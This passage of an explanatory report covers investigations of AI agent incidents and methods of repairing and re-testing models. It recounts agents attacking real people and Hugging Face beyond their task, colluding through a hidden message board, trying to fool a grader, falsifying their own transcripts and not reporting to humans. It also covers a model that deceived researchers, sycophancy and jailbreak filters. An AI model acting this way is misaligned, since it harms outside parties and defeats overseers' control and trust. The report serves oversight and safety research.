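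According to AISI, the task was hard, and in some runs a mistake in the instructions made the agent think it couldn't succeed within the rules. But agents also misbehaved in some runs where they had the instructions they needed. Nobody had told them to leave outsiders alone, and AISI had no monitoring designed to watch the test as it ran. AISI is now building that monitoring, and its staff must justify internet access for each test. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that AISI also scanned about 40,000 transcripts of past tests for similar behaviour. (A transcript is the record of an agent's reasoning and actions.)

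### What the replays added

The August report left open whether Mythos 5 knew that its targets were real. On 23 October, AISI (2026) and Anthropic published separate analyses of the model's behaviour. In AISI's *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the scenario in a simulation and questioned the model about what the task allowed.

In the replays, Mythos 5 often concluded, for invalid reasons, that the people it was attacking were part of the simulation. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies showed similar but less prominent problems.

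These results suggest that "this is only a test" was more an excuse than an honest mistake. But the evidence has a weakness: the people in the replays really were simulated, so the model reached a true conclusion by bad reasoning. Järviniemi and colleagues still recommend that evaluators treat such behaviour as important evidence of a fault, even when the model says it believes it is in a simulation. Otherwise a model could explain away almost anything it did in a test, and a monitor that reads its reasoning might accept the explanation.

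Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) examines the worst run in detail and then the other eight. Both Anthropic and AISI found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model tested. But XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the two disagree about why newer models behaved better. The cause may be better training, or the newer models may be more aware of being tested, in which case the improvement could disappear in real use. Anthropic sells the newer models and benefits if people credit the training, which is a good reason for someone else to investigate the cause.

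### A test operator that investigated itself

AISI designed the test, turned on the internet access, ran the monitoring and then investigated what went wrong, so it had a reason to blame the model rather than its own choices. It was fairly candid, and admitted that it had not reconsidered internet access quickly enough as models became more capable. But it also wrote in its report that "AISI is a capable organisation with strong safety practices", a claim that an outside investigator would have had to check before making.

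AISI's double role also had an advantage, because it already held the records of every run and didn't need permission to read them. Anthropic had the opposite interest, since its model would look better if the test had been run carelessly. Their agreement that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model is therefore more convincing than either finding alone. But Anthropic was assessing its model rather than AISI's procedures, so AISI was still the main judge of its own mistakes.

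In August, AISI said it planned to have METR conduct an independent review and that the two were still working out its scope. This is a sensible remedy, although METR lists AISI among its supporters and would need to disclose that in the review.

### OpenAI's missed warnings

The OpenAI incident took much longer to develop, which gave staff several chances to stop it. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether models can exploit flaws in software. The agents were supposed to have no contact with the internet or with each other. The table is based on the technical report that OpenAI published on 26 August.

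| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | How people responded |
|---|---|---|
| May | Left each other notes on an internal server that supplies software, and reached the internet through it | An internal team saw some of this |
| 27 June | Scanned OpenAI's research network | A security tool raised an alert; on-call staff traced it to ExploitGym and advised that the test need not stop |
| 4–7 July | Overloaded the server, after taking administrator control of it in June | Staff rebuilt the server and let the tests resume |
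| 8–13 July | Got back online and broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face cut off their access on 13 July |
| 16–17 July | | Hugging Face announced the break-in; OpenAI contacted it as a customer worried about its own data |
| 19–20 July | Took over parts of OpenAI's own systems | An alert led OpenAI to stop the test, and it then realised that its agents had probably attacked Hugging Face |

OpenAI disclosed its role on 21 July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several of the warnings the company missed or failed to act on. OpenAI stopped the test 22 days after the alert of 27 June.

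The response was slow even on the last day. The alert came at 12:03 UTC on 19 July, and staff began to stop the runs at 17:37. In between, agents read 956 stored secrets, including security keys, and gained control of more of the company's computers.

Hugging Face, the victim, was the first to notice the break-in and make it public. It later published its own technical account. Adrien Carreira, who helped write it, said the agent "wasn't trying to break things" but was exploring what it could do, and that it behaved somewhat cautiously (Fortune (2026)).

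### The evidence METR received

On 29 July, OpenAI agreed to let two METR employees and a Redwood Research researcher investigate the agents' behaviour. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) explains the terms. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. The investigation covered seven questions about the period from 26 June to 13 July. The agreement ruled out assessing whether OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how good OpenAI's own investigation was, or whether its planned fixes would help.

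METR planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six, over three visits. It began with about 80 transcripts that OpenAI had selected, and soon had about 285. To find out how much was missing, METR picked 100 messages at random from the agents' message board and checked whether it had the transcripts of the agents that wrote them. Most of the messages about the attack came from agents whose transcripts it didn't have. OpenAI repeated the check on a larger sample and estimated that METR's transcripts covered roughly 30% of the relevant activity.

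OpenAI then invited METR back and supplied more transcripts, bringing the total to about 1,300. This time METR found the exact action behind 93 of 100 randomly chosen messages, and judged that the agents in these transcripts accounted for well over 95% of the board's activity. Other auditors should copy this check, because a company can select records in good faith and still leave out most of what happened. METR learned only on the third visit that some agents had falsified parts of their own records.

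Few transcripts were short enough to read in full, so METR gave most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. METR found that it often adopted the viewpoint of the agents it was reading about, and couldn't rule out that it had lied. METR couldn't question the unreleased model behind about 95% of the attacking agents because OpenAI had cut off access to it.

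OpenAI could redact any non-public information, but METR reported that nothing important to the conclusions was redacted except where the text notes it. As with its May risk report, METR admitted that its wish to keep companies cooperating influenced some of its drafting and editing.

### What METR concluded

About 1,200 agents found the message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Around 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Many had been given tasks that were impossible because of faults in the test. OpenAI found that 198 of the 898 tasks (22%) had never been solved by any model, yet these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the board.

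The agents had quickly found a shortcut to the correct answers, but they wrongly believed that an automatic grader would read their transcripts and reject any answer obtained this way. They spent days looking for a way to fool the grader, and broke into Hugging Face mainly to learn how the grader worked. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so the agents could have submitted their answers straight away.

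OpenAI's report instead describes the break-in as an attempt to steal solutions. If METR is right, better protection for the answers would have left the agents' main reason to attack in place, and removing the impossible tasks would probably have done more to prevent the break-in.

Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task, and some called it unethical, but over 90% of those already active on the board joined in. In its scans, METR found three to six agents that considered telling a human, but none that did. Companies therefore shouldn't rely on agents to report each other.

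METR could not explain why the attack died down. A large share of the agents, including all the main coordinators, stopped at about 01:30 on 12 July, more than a day before Hugging Face shut out the rest. METR suspects something outside the agents ended their runs. OpenAI's system records might well contain the answer, but METR could not search them itself.

Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI's 37-page report and METR and Redwood's 91-page one came out on the same day. METR had not seen OpenAI's report beforehand and did not check its claims, so the public knows about the missed warnings only from OpenAI. The admissions are fairly believable because they are unflattering, but nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether it left out others.

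OpenAI has since stopped training the unreleased model and restricted its research systems' access to the internet. It is also writing rules on which kinds of behaviour staff must escalate and who can pause a test.

### How air-accident investigations differ

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates civil aircraft crashes in the United States. It is independent of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates aviation.

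| Feature | US air accident | AISI incident | OpenAI incident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic start | The law requires an investigation | AISI decided to investigate | OpenAI decided to invite METR, 16 days after the attack ended |
| Preserved evidence | The operator must keep the wreckage and records | AISI isolated the machines within an hour | OpenAI kept many records, but some were lost or falsified |
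| Power to obtain records | The NTSB can issue subpoenas | AISI held its own records but could not demand Anthropic's | METR could only ask |
| Published findings | Yes | Yes, in August and October | Yes, after OpenAI's redactions |
| Separation from blame | The law keeps NTSB reports out of lawsuits for damages | No such protection | No such protection |
| Non-binding recommendations | Yes, and the transport department must reply | Yes, to other evaluators | METR did not assess OpenAI's planned fixes |

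In both AI cases, no rule triggered the investigation automatically, the investigators had no power to obtain the developer's records, and the findings had no legal protection. METR had less control over its evidence than AISI did. OpenAI said it preserved the old server's storage when it rebuilt the server in July, but METR saw only one transcript from before the rebuild. OpenAI copied the later messages on 20 July, after agents had regained control of the server, so the agents could have altered the messages, though METR thinks this unlikely. At least 96 transcripts contained falsified entries, all of which appeared to be small experiments. Unlike a crashed aircraft, an AI agent might edit the record of an incident, so developers should store logs where agents can't reach them.

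An investigation that doesn't assign blame can still examine human mistakes. An air-accident investigator would want to ask the staff who let the test continue on 27 June what they knew and whether they felt able to stop it. METR's agreement left these questions out. OpenAI's outside security experts, including CrowdStrike, looked more widely, but OpenAI had retained them to assist its lawyers, which companies often do to keep findings out of court. If the law protected an investigator's report as it protects the NTSB's, OpenAI would have less reason to limit the questions, and Hugging Face could still sue using other evidence.

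The NTSB's independence also avoids AISI's problem. The FAA employs air traffic controllers, but the NTSB investigates when a controller's mistake may have contributed to a crash. The board keeps control of the investigation but lets manufacturers and airlines help because they know the aircraft best. An investigator of AI incidents could use a developer's engineers in the same way.

The main difficulty with copying this system is the number of incidents. METR had already documented dozens across the major AI companies when it called for companies to log every incident and investigate the most serious in depth. Ideally, independent researchers would do or review the investigations (The Decoder). A law could require an outside investigation whenever a model acts without permission against people or systems outside the organisation running it, which would have covered both July incidents.

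Unlike a plane crash, an AI incident may stay hidden unless the company looks for it. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), by Anthropic, states that on 30 July the company reported three cases of its models gaining unauthorised access to real systems. In a separate review, Anthropic counted four cases and described a search in which Claude reviewed 9.2 million flagged transcripts. If every discovery led to an investigation, a company might prefer not to search. Penalising companies for concealing incidents, but not for finding them, would reduce this problem.

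Nonbinding recommendations can still work. Recipients of the NTSB's recommendations have historically adopted about four in five of them, partly because the board publishes their replies and the FAA can turn good recommendations into rules. The United States has no comparable regulator for AI, so a developer could ignore an investigator's advice with few consequences.

### Failures a drill could have exposed

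The alert of 27 June reached the right people, who found the cause and decided to let the test continue. In a tabletop exercise, a facilitator could have told the on-call team that agents were using a server to contact each other and get around the network's limits, then asked who had to stop the test. OpenAI would probably have discovered that it had no clear rule for this. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. That would be an improvement, but the June alert came even earlier, and staff still let the test continue.

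A drill could also have shown that information wasn't reaching senior staff. Some employees knew about the message board, but when the tests resumed on 7 July, the leaders responsible for incident response weren't aware that it existed or of its significance. An observer could have checked what each person knew before they approved the restart.

A functional test would have measured how long it took to shut down ExploitGym. On 19 July, staff did not begin the shutdown until more than five and a half hours after the alert. If they had met the targets OpenAI has since set for its most serious alerts, they would have paused ExploitGym by about 13:00, before the agents read the stored secrets. But those targets apply to a different monitoring system, and OpenAI is still building a tool to halt tests across the company.

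AISI's weak point was detection, since it contained the incident within an hour of learning about it. Before the test, AISI could have had a harmless program send messages from the test system to a colleague posing as an outsider, and timed how long security staff took to notice. If they had taken three days, AISI would have known it needed a monitor for the test itself.

Drills would have been much less likely to reveal the unknown software flaws that the agents used, or that hundreds of agents would cooperate. Few organisers would have thought of that scenario before July.

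## How can a model be repaired, and how is the repair checked?

A developer can repair a failing model by changing what surrounds it, such as its filters, or by changing the model itself. Changing the surroundings takes minutes or days but leaves the fault in the model. Changing the model usually takes longer and can cause new faults, but it sometimes fixes the cause. Developers often need both. If a chatbot starts to write ransomware on request, staff could block all requests for code within minutes, improve the filter overnight, and spend the next few weeks training the model to refuse.

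The table lists the main options, roughly from fastest to slowest. The times are rough estimates for a well-prepared developer that runs the model on its own servers.

| Change | What it alters | Rough time | Who can do it | What it can fix | What it can break |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restricting access | Accounts, tools or features | Minutes | Staff on call | Almost any harm, while the restriction lasts | Service for honest customers |
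| New system prompt | The standing instructions the model reads before each conversation | Hours | Any engineer who can edit and test the prompt | Tone and simple habits | Answers on other subjects |
| New or updated filter | A separate classifier | Hours to days | Engineers with examples of the failure | Requests or answers on a recognisable subject | Harmless requests that look similar |
| Rollback | The whole model or configuration | Minutes for a filter, about a day for a large model | Operations staff, if the old version still works | Faults that the update introduced | The update's improvements |
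| Steering | Activations, while the model runs | Days, once researchers know what to change | Interpretability researchers with the weights | Broad tendencies, such as dishonesty | The coherence of answers |
| Fine-tuning | The weights, usually slightly | Days to weeks | Training staff with the weights and good examples | Learned habits | Other guardrails and abilities |
| Unlearning | The weights, to suppress chosen knowledge | Days to weeks | Specialists with the weights | Easy access to dangerous knowledge | Related harmless knowledge |
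| Retraining | All the weights | Months | A large team with the data and computing power | Faults that come from the training data | Anything, since the result is a new model |
| Withdrawal | Whether anyone can use the model | Minutes to switch off, months to move customers elsewhere | Executives | Every fault, on the developer's own servers | Customers' products |

### Restrictions and system prompts

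Restricting access is the fastest option because nobody has to understand the fault first. But the harmful answers return when staff lift the restriction, unless they have changed something else.

An engineer can rewrite a system prompt in an hour and undo the change just as quickly. Rewriting the prompt works best for habits that instructions easily correct, such as excessive praise. It is a weak defence against a user determined to get a forbidden answer, because the model's answer also depends on the rest of the conversation. New instructions can make unrelated answers worse. For example, a chatbot told to be cautious about encryption might refuse to help a shop protect its customers' data.

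### Filters, from 2024 to 2026

A developer that discovers a new jailbreak can update its filter to block it. *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) tested how well this works when the developer has seen very few examples. The researchers attacked three models with six known families of jailbreak and gave the defence only one successful attack from each family. They then had a language model write many variations on each example, and trained the input filter on these along with ordinary requests.

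The retrained filter cut the success rate of further attacks from the same families by a factor of more than 240, and that of variants it had not seen by a factor of more than 15. Across both sets, about 12% of attacks succeeded when the researchers trained the filter without extra variations of the attacks, compared with about 1.3% when they used up to 1,000 variations per family. The filter refused only slightly more harmless requests than before. A simpler method that looked for patterns in the text also worked well on familiar attacks, but it lost much more of its effect on the variants.

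The experiment assumed that the developer could recognise a successful attack afterwards, but in practice this may take days. Peng and colleagues also warn that rapid response is inadequate on its own if a single harmful answer can cause great damage. For example, blocking further requests for a biological weapon would be too late if the model had already answered one.

Constitutional classifiers, which Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic introduced in 2025, are filters meant to stop such requests from the start. The developer writes a "constitution" describing what the filters should block, then trains them on artificial examples based on it. The first version refused 0.38% of real traffic and added 23% to the cost of running the model.

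Its successor, described in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), uses much less computing and refuses fewer requests. A very simple classifier checks the model's activations during every conversation and passes about 5.5% of traffic to a larger classifier, which evaluates the question and answer together. In a month-long trial on real traffic, the system flagged 0.05% of requests. That would mean 5,000 refusals in 10 million requests, compared with 38,000 at the 2025 rate. The system needed only about 3.5% of the extra computing that the researchers' version of the older filters required.

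People hired to attack the new system spent about 1,736 hours and made some 198,000 attempts. They found one serious flaw, but no single method that produced detailed answers to all eight test questions. Attackers had found 13 serious flaws in the older filters in 695,000 attempts. The new system's lower rate is encouraging but could be luck. At the older rate, 198,000 attempts would turn up 3.7 flaws on average, and one or none about 12% of the time. The evidence that the new system reduces cost and false alarms is therefore stronger than the evidence that it improves security.

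The researchers all worked at Anthropic, which sells the models these filters protect. The filters cover only chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, so they would not stop a chatbot from writing ransomware or flattering its users.

### The GPT-4o rollback

In April 2025 OpenAI had to reverse an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, which 500 million people were using each week. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the failure and the repair in unusual detail.

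OpenAI released the update over Thursday 24 and Friday 25 April. The new version's answers were noticeably more sycophantic, meaning that they were too focused on pleasing the user. They flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse, which could harm somebody in a mental health crisis.

The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial separately. One added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers as an extra reward during training. People sometimes prefer an agreeable answer to a correct one. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had limited flattery.

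Before release, the update did well on OpenAI's standard tests, and people in a small trial seemed to like it. The safety tests mostly covered direct harm by malicious users, and no test in the release process measured sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk for some time. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the positive results from users. Users' approval was a poor check for sycophancy because people often enjoy flattery.

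By Sunday it was clear that the update had gone wrong. Late that night OpenAI changed the system prompt, which quickly reduced much of the harm, and on Monday it began a full rollback. The rollback took about 24 hours because staff wanted to keep the service stable and avoid causing new problems. A developer can restore an old filter in minutes, as in the earlier drill example, but replacing a model that serves hundreds of millions of people takes longer.

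The rollback worked because OpenAI still had a usable earlier version with more balanced behaviour. It would not have helped with a fault that both versions shared. It also removed any improvements in the update, which was meant to make better use of memory and more recent data. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI therefore promised further changes to training and system prompts. The company also decided to add sycophancy tests to its release process and let behaviour problems block a launch even when user trials look good.

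### Steering the activations

Auditors sometimes alter the activations of a test copy, a technique called steering, and a developer could do the same to the model that customers use. Steering leaves the weights unchanged, so staff can switch the correction off at once if it causes trouble.

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI tried steering on versions of GPT-4o that they had trained to misbehave. They found a pattern in the activations, which they called a "toxic persona", that was also active when the model read speech by morally questionable characters. Subtracting this pattern suppressed the misbehaviour. Subtracting too much makes a model incoherent, so they limited the strength to keep incoherent answers at 10% or below. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues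 (2026) later reduced misbehaviour in four open-weight models almost to its original level by steering single patterns.

Other repairs have been less complete. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports on a version of Llama 3.3 70B trained on risky financial advice. It gave misaligned answers 40.7% of the time, while the original model gave none. Two methods of steering it towards honesty reduced the rate to 24.2% and 20.8%. The same methods raised its score on a separate honesty test from 46.2% to 79.4% and 74.6%, well above the original model's 56.3%. A developer that tested only for honesty would have thought the repair had fully worked, although more than half of the misaligned answers remained.

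### Fine-tuning and its side effects

Fine-tuning is the usual way to change a model's behavior permanently. The developer collects requests that the model handled badly, writes good answers to them, and trains the model on the pairs. If the chatbot wrote ransomware for people who asked in Swahili, the examples would include refusals in Swahili. The training may take only hours, but collecting good examples and testing the result take much longer.

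The main danger is that training a model on a narrow task can change its behavior on unrelated ones. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o to write insecure code without warning the user. The model then misbehaved on subjects unrelated to code, for example by praising Nazis or giving dangerous medical advice. Researchers call this effect emergent misalignment. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports that the original misalignment rates were 20% of answers to eight selected questions and 6% of answers to a broader set of 48. The effect largely disappeared when Betley's team presented the same code as material for a security course, so the model seems to learn something from what the examples imply about their author.

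Wang and colleagues produced the same effect with bad advice on health, law, car maintenance and other subjects. They then mixed in good examples and varied the share of bad ones. Mild misbehaviour appeared when 25% of the examples were subtly wrong health advice, or when 75% were insecure code. Repair data may contain many mistakes if staff write it in a hurry or another model writes it, even though no developer would choose bad examples on purpose.

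Training a model on good examples is much safer than training it on harmful ones. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, trained eight open-weight models on 13 harmful datasets. For 12 of these, they also trained the models on the same requests with good answers, which caused almost no broad misbehaviour. However, *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) cites several studies in which fine-tuning on harmless data made models less likely to refuse dangerous requests. A developer that trains a chatbot to be more helpful with coding should therefore test again whether the chatbot refuses such requests.

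Fine-tuning can also reverse the damage. Wang and colleagues retrained a model that misbehaved after training on insecure code. About 120 examples of secure code reduced its rate of misaligned answers to 0.1%. A similar amount of correct health advice reduced the rate to 0.5%, but the model was then more likely to write insecure code than the one retrained on secure code. Examples close to the original fault therefore seem to repair it better. Some kinds of misbehaviour remained above their original level even after longer training.

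Some of these repairs may only appear to have worked. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) repaired similar models with up to 10,000 examples of helpful and harmless conversation. The repaired GPT-4o models then gave almost no misaligned answers to the standard questions. When the researchers asked for answers in a format resembling computer code, the rate was ten times higher, at 0.41%. This is still low, but the original model's rate was zero.

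The hidden fault was much larger when harmful and harmless examples were mixed in the training data from the start. In one experiment, 20% of the examples were recipes for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient, and the rest were normal recipes without fish. The resulting model answered ordinary questions normally, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when somebody mentioned being bored on a fishing trip. In another experiment, 20% of the examples were insecure code. The model misbehaved in under 0.4% of its answers to standard questions, but in 22.3% of its answers to prompts that resembled code.

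Developers can also try to prevent such damage during training. One method, inoculation prompting, tells the model in the training examples that the bad behaviour is acceptable there, so that it is less likely to behave badly elsewhere. Anthropic has used it on its own models. Dubiński and colleagues found that it reduced misbehaviour on standard tests, but that some models still misbehaved under harmless system prompts, such as an instruction to be truthful. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* describes a method that blocks certain patterns of activation throughout training, which cut misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero. The researchers tried this on only one model, and it may leave hidden faults.

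### Whether unlearning removes knowledge

A model that has learned to refuse dangerous requests often still has the knowledge needed to answer them, and a jailbreak can reveal it. Unlearning is further training that tries to remove that knowledge. If it worked fully, it would be a much stronger repair than teaching the model to refuse.

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, devised a good test of whether unlearning has removed knowledge from a model. They made a model unlearn unrelated facts, such as the years of major events, then retaught it four-fifths of them and tested it on the rest. Learning the year of one event doesn't reveal the year of another, so correct answers beyond chance had to come from knowledge still in the weights.

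After this retraining, the model regained at least 88% of the accuracy it would have had without unlearning. This held for all three unlearning methods in the study, as long as the method had not badly damaged the model's other knowledge. Unlearning had therefore hidden most of the facts without removing them. Deeb and Roger also found signs that researchers may overestimate how well unlearning works if they test it on facts they have just taught the model, because these seem easier to remove than facts it learned in its original training.

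Later research has mostly confirmed the problem. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, cites work which concluded that unlearning is about as easy to undo as ordinary safety training. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) reports that even harmless fine-tuning on an unrelated task can bring the knowledge back. An update meant to improve a model's French could therefore restore dangerous knowledge that the developer had removed. The developer should repeat the tests for that knowledge after every update.

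Researchers are trying to make unlearning last, but this can have side effects. *Not All Change Is Damage* (2026) finds that two models can resist relearning about equally well while one is much worse at learning new tasks. The survey also describes models that gave worse answers to innocent questions containing words from the material they had unlearned. A chatbot that had unlearned ransomware might give a hospital's security staff a poor answer when they asked how to recover from an attack.

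Hiding knowledge in a model still makes it harder to reach, so unlearning may add useful protection if customers can't fine-tune the model and filters check their requests. It is much less useful if an attacker has the weights.

### Retraining, withdrawal and the decision not to release

The surest way to keep knowledge out of a model is to leave it out of the training data. For an existing model, this means cleaning the data and training again from scratch, which Deeb and Roger consider impractical because the datasets are so large. Retraining would also take months and produce a new model with its own unknown faults, so it makes more sense as a plan for the next model than as a response to an incident.

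A developer can instead withdraw the model, and in the EU the Commission can require this in serious cases. If the model runs on the developer's servers, staff can switch it off within minutes. But hospitals, banks and software companies may have built products on it, and replacing it could take them months. Withdrawal may also push some customers to an older model with worse guardrails.

Stopping a model is easier before release than after. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed on 28 September that it would not release its newest model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because of safety concerns. The model had reportedly tried to deceive researchers during internal tests and had acted beyond its assigned tasks, according to *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026). OpenAI lost a launch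 planned for October, but no customer had come to depend on the model. This differs from the GPT-4o case, in which OpenAI repaired a model already in use.

### Why nobody can recall released weights

Most of these repairs assume that the developer controls every copy of the model. If the weights are open or have been stolen, the developer can release a repaired version, but it can't make anyone install it or delete the old one.

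*Preemptive LLM Unlearning against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing* (2026) points out that filters remain useful where a company runs the model as a service, but can't stop a user from changing the weights. Any lasting protection has to be in the weights before release.

So far, protection against tampering has been weak. Hossain and colleagues tested 21 open-weight models, most of them small and five with special defences against tampering. They used nine kinds of tampering, with 40 settings for each combination of model and method. For every model in the main test, at least one method raised a score for harmful answers above 0.74 on a scale from 0 to 1, while reducing performance on a test of general ability by no more than 10%.

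A developer of open-weight models should therefore treat publication as irreversible and complete the checks before release that a developer of closed models might repeat afterwards. It can also leave dangerous material out of the training data, which should make the knowledge harder to restore than if it were suppressed after training.

### Testing a repaired model

The tester should first reproduce the original failure on a saved copy of the model, with the same filters, system prompt and settings. Because a model can answer the same request differently each time, the tester should repeat the request enough times to estimate how often the failure occurred before the repair. Without that estimate, passing the tests afterward may not show that the repair worked. For example, a chatbot that wrote ransomware once in every 5,000 requests would pass 1,000 tests in a row about 82% of the time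 without any repair.

Next, the tester should try variants of the request in other languages, formats and contexts, including some unknown to the people who made the repair. The filter in the study by Peng and colleagues did far better on familiar attacks than on new variants, so testing only familiar attacks would have greatly overstated its strength. The variants should also include requests that resemble whatever training data caused the fault. Without such requests, Dubiński and colleagues would have judged their fishing model safe.

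The repair may have damaged something else, so the tester should give the old and repaired versions the same set of ordinary tasks. Harmless requests close to the forbidden subject are especially useful. If the repair was meant to stop a chatbot from helping with ransomware, for example, the tester should check that the chatbot still helps people make backups and encrypt their own files.

A single safety score is not enough to find new faults caused by a repair. Domingues and colleagues built a benchmark of 3,202 test items that scores eight kinds of misbehaviour separately, including deception, discrimination and sycophancy. Models with nearly the same overall rate of misbehaviour often had very different faults. A repair could therefore make a model less deceptive but more discriminatory without changing its overall score. The benchmark also measures coherence, ability and refusals, because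 an incoherent model can look malicious and a model that refuses everything can look safe. The researchers trained each combination of model and data only once, so some differences may be due to chance.

After these tests, the developer can release the repaired version to a small share of users and watch for complaints, unusual refusals and signs of the old fault. It should keep the previous version ready and decide beforehand which results would make it reverse the change, since it will be reluctant to reverse it once customers like the new version. OpenAI needed about two days of real use to recognise the problem with GPT-4o. Its earlier trial missed the problem because it measured the wrong thing, so a longer trial with the same measure might have missed it too.

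### What 1,000 clean tests can prove

A tester who sees no failures in n independent trials can say with 95% confidence that the true failure rate is below about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three, and the invented audit with 300 refusals was one case of it. It follows from the chance that a model with failure rate p passes n tests in a row, which is (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>. The upper bound is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

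(1 − p)<sup>n</sup> = 0.05

Taking the natural logarithm of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. For a small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so p ≈ 3/n.

| Trials without a failure | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures this still allows in 10 million attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 100,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 30,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 3,000 |
| 3 million | 0.0001% | 10 |

After 1,000 trials without a failure, the true failure rate may be far below 0.3%, or even zero, but the tests can't show this. Whether an upper bound of 0.3% is low enough depends on the harm. A rate of 0.3% might be acceptable for clumsy flattery, but not for usable instructions for a weapon. Automated tests make 10,000 trials practical for many faults. Three million trials would be difficult if people had to judge the answers, which is one reason developers also need to monitor real use.

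By the same arithmetic, a small test can easily miss a hidden fault. The repaired GPT-4o models misbehaved in 0.41% of answers when the prompt resembled code. A tester who had guessed the right kind of prompt but ran only 100 trials would see no failure about two times in three. The tester would need about 730 trials for a 95% chance of seeing at least one.

The trials also have to be independent. If a tester collects 100 answers to each of ten requests, a fault that depends on the wording of the request may not appear in any of the 1,000 answers. In the same GPT-4o experiment, substantial misbehaviour appeared on only two of the eight questions, so a tester who had chosen only the other six would probably have approved the model.

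### Attackers who adapt

The rule of three works for customers who stumble on a fault, provided the tests resemble their requests, but not for people who search for one. Suppose one wording in a million gets past a filter. Random tests would almost never find it, but an attacker who did could use it every time and share it. The filter could then fail on a large share of all harmful requests, up from almost none, even though nobody had changed the model.

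Cunningham and colleagues, for example, tested an earlier, two-stage version of their system in a programme that paid people to find flaws. In 569,000 attempts, participants found five serious flaws but no universal jailbreak, which here means one method that worked on all the test questions. The rule of three would put the rate of finding a universal jailbreak below about one in 190,000 attempts. Experts outside the programme nevertheless found universal jailbreaks, though they needed considerable effort and automated tools.

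For a guardrail against deliberate misuse, the number of clean trials is therefore less informative than who attacked it and for how long. The one serious flaw in the final system took 30 hours to find. A good test would use skilled attackers and tell them how the repair works, because real attackers may eventually find out. Peng and colleagues warn that someone who knew how their filter learned from past attacks might be able to design an attack that it handled badly.

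The developer should test the repaired guardrail again whenever a new attack technique becomes public, and use any successful attack to update the filter.

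## Should auditors have the right to alter or retrain a model?

Auditors already alter test copies of models, and the deepest access that *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) describes includes fine-tuning. The dispute is over whether auditors should also have the right to fix a failed guardrail by changing the model that people use.

No safety auditor appears to have the right to alter or retrain a model today. But an auditor could influence a repair in many weaker ways, and most of the disagreement is about how far those weaker powers should go.

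### Seven possible powers

The table lists the powers an auditor could have, from weakest to strongest. The last column is a rough guide, because liability depends on the contract and local law.

| Power | What the auditor must know | Access it needs | Who is probably liable if the fix causes harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommend a fix | What failed, and roughly what might help | The access it had for the audit | The developer, which chose to follow the advice |
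| Require a reply | What failed | The developer's written answer and the records behind it | The developer |
| Re-test the model | How to reproduce the failure and look for side effects | The old and repaired versions, with the same settings | The developer; perhaps the auditor, if it carelessly passed a bad repair |
| Withdraw a certificate | Whether the model still meets the standard | Current test results and notice of every change | The developer |
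| Stop deployment | Whether the model does more harm running than switched off | Data on the harm and on who depends on the model | The developer for the fix; the auditor for an unjustified stop |
| Specify the fix | What caused the failure, and what else the change will affect | Weights, training data and the developer's own tests | Both, if the auditor chose badly and the developer carried it out |
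| Carry out the fix | All of this, and how to run the developer's training and release systems | Permission to change the live model | The auditor, and perhaps the developer that supplies the model |

The powers that Brundage and colleagues propose are near the top of the table. They expect audit reports to include recommendations and want new reviews after serious incidents and major changes, which would in effect let auditors re-test a repair. They cite safety problems that British and American government testers found before release, and that developers then fixed, as evidence that finding faults can be enough.

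Stopping a system requires much less knowledge of the fault than repairing it does. The FAA grounded Boeing's 737 MAX in March 2019, within days of the second fatal crash and before any finding of cause (Perez, 2026, *The Law of Stop*). The agency needed only good reason to think the aircraft was unsafe.

But a stop can also do damage if the person who orders it doesn't know what depends on the system. In 2013, firefighters responding to a fire on a parked locomotive in Quebec shut down its engine, as the railway's instructions directed. The engine had been supplying air to the train's brakes. The train later rolled into the town of Lac-Mégantic, where it derailed and caught fire, killing 47 people. An auditor who switched off a misbehaving AI agent might not know that it was also running a hospital's backup system.

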